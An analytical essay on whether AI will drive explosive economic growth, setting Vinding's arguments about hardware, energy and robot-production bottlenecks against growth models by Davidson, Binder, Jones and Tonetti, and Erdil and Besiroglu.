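What AI can discover is easier to see in mathematics, because anyone with the training can check a published proof or counterexample. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, held that every polynomial map in a certain class has an inverse that is also a polynomial map. In 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions and above.

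A METR note, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), looked for signs that such results were becoming more frequent. By August 2026, AI had helped solve three problems from five well-known lists of open questions. The note describes this as weak evidence of acceleration, because the lists are short and mathematicians solve few of the listed problems in any year.

The volume of mathematical writing has risen. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv nearly doubled, from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. But more papers need not mean proportionally more knowledge. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, compared arXiv papers over several years and found no increase in results per paper. Output per author had risen since late 2022, mostly because papers had more co-authors.

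These findings make it hard to argue that AI adds nothing to research, but they don't yet show that the world economy is growing faster. METR measured how quickly one company improves its products on tasks with clear answers. A better model raises GWP only when businesses use it to produce more, and a counterexample in algebra has no measurable effect on output in the year someone finds it.

If all research in the world suddenly became twice as fast, technology that had been improving by 1 percent a year would improve by 2 percent, and world growth might rise from 3 percent to about 4, still far short of an explosion. By Bloom's estimate, research effort would then have to grow by more than 6 percent a year to keep technology improving at 2 percent.

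Vinding argued in 2022 that if human thinking were the main limit on growth, growth should already be rising as computers take over more of that thinking. World growth still isn't rising, which fits both Vinding's view and Davidson's. In Davidson's model, growth takes off only once machines do nearly all the work, and people still do much of it.

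## Whether hardware, energy and other bottlenecks would hold growth down

In Davidson's model, people reinvest part of what they produce in more machines, and the machines do the research. Vinding doubts the world can build those machines fast enough. In 2021 he asked Karnofsky why anyone should expect an unprecedented explosion in computer hardware when hardware progress was slowing, or whether growth could explode without one.

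### The hardware argument

Information technology has driven much of the growth of recent decades, and Moore's law made it steadily cheaper. Vinding wrote in 2021 that the law would end within a few years, and in 2022 he cited a projected ceiling around 2025. A silicon transistor cannot be smaller than an atom, and quantum effects cause problems well before transistors reach that size. He thought it unclear whether other kinds of hardware would take over. He also did not expect better software to compensate, because software has mostly improved in step with the hardware it runs on.

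Vinding's evidence that the slowdown had already begun came from the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The 500th machine improved exponentially until about 2010, and the fastest machine until about 2013. By 2021, he noted, the combined performance of all 500 was below what the 1993–2013 trend implied for the fastest one alone. In 2022 he put the fastest machine an order of magnitude below its trend.

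That slowdown is real, but the ranking is a poor guide to AI hardware because it covers only machines whose owners submit a test result, which AI companies need not do. The computing power used to train the largest AI models is a more direct measure, and it grew exponentially from 2012 to 2018. Vinding accepted this as evidence against him, but replied that the growth did not seem to have continued after 2018 and was mostly unsustainable anyway. For example, the AI laboratory DeepMind lost $154 million in 2016, $341 million in 2017 and $572 million in 2018.

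The claim that growth in the computing power used to train AI had stopped around 2018 was wrong. In an appendix added to his 2022 post in March 2023, Vinding cited an estimate that this figure was growing about 750-fold every two years for large language models. He still thought growth had slowed since 2018, but that is a much weaker claim. He also noted that investment in AI had kept rising, so DeepMind's losses turned out to be a poor warning sign. It is still unclear whether the industry can earn enough to pay for this expansion indefinitely.

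Vinding's claim about software has held up in part. METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli credits much of the gain to extra computing power for experiments. Vinding expected Moore's law to decline gradually rather than stop suddenly in 2025, so the passing of that date is little evidence for or against his view.

### Vinding's later forecasts

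The 2023 appendix, which Vinding updated until September 2024, gives three reasons to expect AI progress to slow within a few years. The first is that training runs would become too expensive. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser had calculated that the cost of the largest runs could not keep growing at its 2012–2020 rate beyond 2026, because a single run would then cost more than the United States produces in a year. Economic growth could in theory have made such a run affordable, but Vinding gave less than a 10 percent chance that US or world GDP would more than double by 2027.

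Both forecasts have held. Nobody spends close to US GDP on training a model, and at 3 percent annual growth the world economy expands by only about 13 percent in four years. But these were easy forecasts, because costs were already rising more slowly than in Lohn and Musser's extrapolation, as Vinding himself noted, and Davidson's probabilities for this century did not depend on a doubling by 2027.

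His second reason was that computer memory had improved only 1.4- to 2-fold every two years, far more slowly than demand for computing had grown. His third was that developers would probably use up nearly all high-quality text before 2026. Either shortage may have made progress more expensive, and how much they will matter later is unclear. But the slowdown he inferred from them has not appeared, at least not at Anthropic.

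### Efficiency and energy limits

Many machines outside computing are also close to their physical limits. Electric motors and pumps are about 90 percent efficient, as Vinding points out, so a perfect motor would do only 11 percent more work with the same electricity. The best solar cells convert more than 40 percent of the light that reaches them into electricity. He estimates that their efficiency could at most double, whereas it has improved more than 40-fold since the late nineteenth century.

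Karnofsky replied that his argument required only enough acceleration for people to develop something as transformative as digital minds, not a large efficiency gain in any particular energy technology. He accepted that some essential technology near its limit might prevent this, but said the essay was not specific enough to show that one would.

A commenter on the 2022 post called Vinding's examples "seriously cherry picked" and offered others:

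- When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a heat pump could in theory deliver about 30 units of heat per unit of electricity, and current ones deliver about four.
- A typical field turns around 0.1 percent of the sunlight it receives into food, and raising animals is about ten times less efficient.
- Breaking up rock, a basic step in mining, is only about 1 percent efficient.
- Ordinary computing could become about 100,000 times more efficient, and reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could go much further.

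Vinding answered that he had not meant his examples to be representative. He agreed that there is plenty of room for growth in absolute terms and said he doubted only that anyone could use up that room explosively fast.

Vinding's longest discussion of ultimate limits is in an older work, *The future of growth* (2017). He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that computers would reach the limits of physics within 250 years if Moore's law continued. He also cites the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed that energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold every century. At that rate, solar panels would have to cover all the land on Earth in less than 350 years, and humanity would need the entire output of the sun within 1,350 years.

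These limits restrict the economy's size much more than its growth rate. Growth of 2.3 percent a year for 350 years multiplies energy use almost 3,000 times, which is between eleven and twelve doublings. If energy use doubled every year instead, the panels would cover the land after about twelve years of explosive growth. Vinding makes a similar point about Hanson's scenario, in which an economy uses up millennia of ordinary growth within decades.

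Vinding's stronger argument about energy is that the speed at which people can build power stations may limit economic growth. The world economy and its energy use have grown closely together, and growth in energy production has slowed in recent decades. He doubts that better software could reverse this slowdown, because an energy boom requires physical construction.

### More machines instead of better ones

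Another commenter on the 2022 post answered the question Vinding had asked Karnofsky. The commenter expected AI to cause an explosion in the *amount* of hardware, with far more chip factories and mines, along with large gains in software. It would then hardly matter if each chip stayed close to its present efficiency.

Vinding thought that expansion without efficiency gains was even less likely. When computing stops getting cheaper, each addition costs more than people are used to, and the economy that supplies the investment also grows more slowly. He noted that the number of robots was growing by roughly 12 percent a year. If robots eventually make up the working population and their number keeps growing at that rate, the economy cannot grow faster than 12 percent a year unless output per robot rises.

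The commenter objected that past growth rates are a poor guide to future growth once a new technology overtakes its rival. It takes about 20 years to raise and train a human worker, but a factory might produce a skilled robot in days. Once robots can do the same work, companies have a reason to build them much faster. Projecting robot numbers from the years when robots were worse than people would be like forecasting fusion power from the number of fusion plants built before fusion was cheap.

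Vinding replied that machines have been overtaking people one task at a time for decades, rather than all at once, and that companies have bought them roughly in proportion while world growth fell by almost half. He added that even steady 12 percent annual growth in the number of robots is substantial, since after 20 years factories would add more robots in a single year than they had in total at the start.

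The 12 percent figure already looks low as a guide to production. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output doubles about every three years on average across different kinds of robot, or 26 percent growth a year. The comparison is loose because Vinding counted robots in use and this average includes drones. Epoch AI also identifies a bottleneck of the sort he had in mind, the supply of high-precision reducers, which are gears that slow a motor down and increase its force. Humanoid robots need them, and current supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is still roughly 30 times current output, and the limit should rise as suppliers respond, but output can't grow much faster than its present trend until new factories open.

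### Vinding's two models

Vinding bases his argument for gradual change on the two models in his 2022 post. In Model 1, human thinking is by far the main bottleneck to technological progress. Once machines surpass people at enough kinds of thinking, the bottleneck disappears and the economy might double within months or weeks. He associates this view with writers such as I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom.

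In Model 2, thinking is one bottleneck among many. Progress also depends on scientific instruments, mines, factories and power stations, and each generation of tools helps to make the next. Nobody can build an advanced chip by thought alone. These other bottlenecks would remain even if AI surpassed humans in every cognitive ability, so Vinding expects technological progress to roughly follow existing trends.

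The second commenter accepted most of Model 2 but still found explosive growth plausible, because machines might gradually overtake people at physical work as well as thinking, until companies could expand every important input quickly. Vinding conceded that Model 2 does not rule this out, but he thought the model made an explosion much less likely because no single breakthrough would be enough to cause one.

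Both sides therefore accept that there are many bottlenecks but disagree about how much they would limit growth. Vinding's models contain no numbers that could be used to settle this.

### Weak links

The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to quantify bottlenecks in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, which models production as a set of tasks that are all essential. Their model uses the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, total output stays finite even when machines perform most tasks infinitely well. They use a low value, 0.3.

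Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, while output from all other tasks stays the same. The economy then grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive labour accounts for a third of GDP. Automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise GDP by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3 and by half if σ is 0.5, and would more than triple GDP if σ is 0.75.

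These small gains depend on the freed workers not moving to other tasks. Suppose 20 people in a workshop each do one of the 20 tasks needed to make a chair, and together they make one chair an hour. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks and do them instantly. If the 19 freed workers go home, the workshop still makes one chair an hour, because the last person works no faster. If they all move to the last task, it makes 20 an hour. After that, output grows only as fast as workers are added or get better at the remaining task.

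Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, uses the same reasoning in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) to argue that such bottlenecks are weaker than they look. If people must still do one task in 20, Binder writes, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. A 20-fold increase over ten years is growth of 35 percent a year, above Davidson's threshold, but over a century it is only 3 percent a year. A task that nobody can automate rules out endless acceleration, but it still allows a decade of explosive growth if the other tasks are automated quickly.

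The same limit applies to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the most research that L people can support with unlimited computing power as L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where α is the share of research tasks that AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With α at 0.95 and σ at 0.5, 100 researchers could do the work of 40,000. Going beyond that requires AI to take over more of the remaining tasks, and if the share left to people shrinks too slowly, human labor eventually limits the pace of research.

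### How slowly weak links give way

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, using a model in which automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. They estimate that machines in US private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If that gap continues, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In a second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth then starts at 4.2 percent, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and, unless people must always do some essential task, becomes infinite before 2060. In May, Jones presented updated simulations in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fast case.

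If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. But in the slow simulation, that 3 percent makes no visible difference for the next 75 years.

These results support Vinding's claim that bottlenecks can hold growth down for decades, but they contradict his forecast that growth will keep declining, since it accelerates for at least fifty years in both simulations. They also undercut his argument that computers should already have raised growth if human thinking were the main constraint. Computers became extremely good at a limited set of tasks, but other tasks still depended on people, and those tasks held growth down. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023, however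 much the existing machines improved.

The estimates are rough. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to list tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) adds that the model spreads innovation across all tasks, although companies have strong reasons to focus innovation on bottlenecks. The model also has no separate category for AI workers, whose number could grow through investment.

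The main disagreement may be about timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the framework but expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030 and economic growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. Human labour would then no longer be the weak link, but energy might be.

### How fast machines could build more machines

If AI and robots can do all the work, growth depends on what they cost and how much output people reinvest. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that growth exceeds 30 percent a year, without any technological progress, when

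cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

Here *s* is the share of output saved and invested. Using a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power, they put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, so a savings rate of 20 percent, which rich countries have reached before, is enough. That cost leaves out robot bodies. If each worker also needed a $30,000 robot, the required rate would rise to about 43 percent.

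Erdil and Besiroglu also consider inputs that nobody can expand quickly, such as land. They calculate that growth would still accelerate once AI did the research, even if shortages of them meant that doubling all machines raised output by only about 60 percent, and even if ideas were as hard to find as Bloom estimates. They criticise many arguments about physical limits for not working out how much growth the limits would allow, and the same criticism applies to Vinding's. But they give a growth explosion no better than even odds, partly because energy and other inputs might be hard to expand and governments might restrict AI.

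Binder uses US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, rather than an abstract economy. Assuming that AI does all the work with 2017 production methods, he finds that physical output could double about once a year. Allowing for construction time, it could double in well under two years. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months. Today's economy can't expand like this because there would be no one to staff the extra factories.

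Binder argues that power supply would slow the boom without stopping it. Electricity production would take about four years to double at first and another two to double again. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the economy's doubling time to nearly two years. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in mineral prices would make little difference.

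Davidson has since written about the same subject with MacAskill. *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes three phases of industrial expansion: AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human help, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss an argument that the economy could double every week, and the limits on natural resources that might prevent this.

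Binder's figures are much more modest, and they describe what an automated economy could do if its owners chose to expand it. They also measure physical output, not GDP. Machines might make goods so abundant that their prices collapse, while services people want from other people take up a growing share of spending. Factories could then double their output every year while gross world product (GWP), the measure in Davidson's threshold, grew much more slowly.
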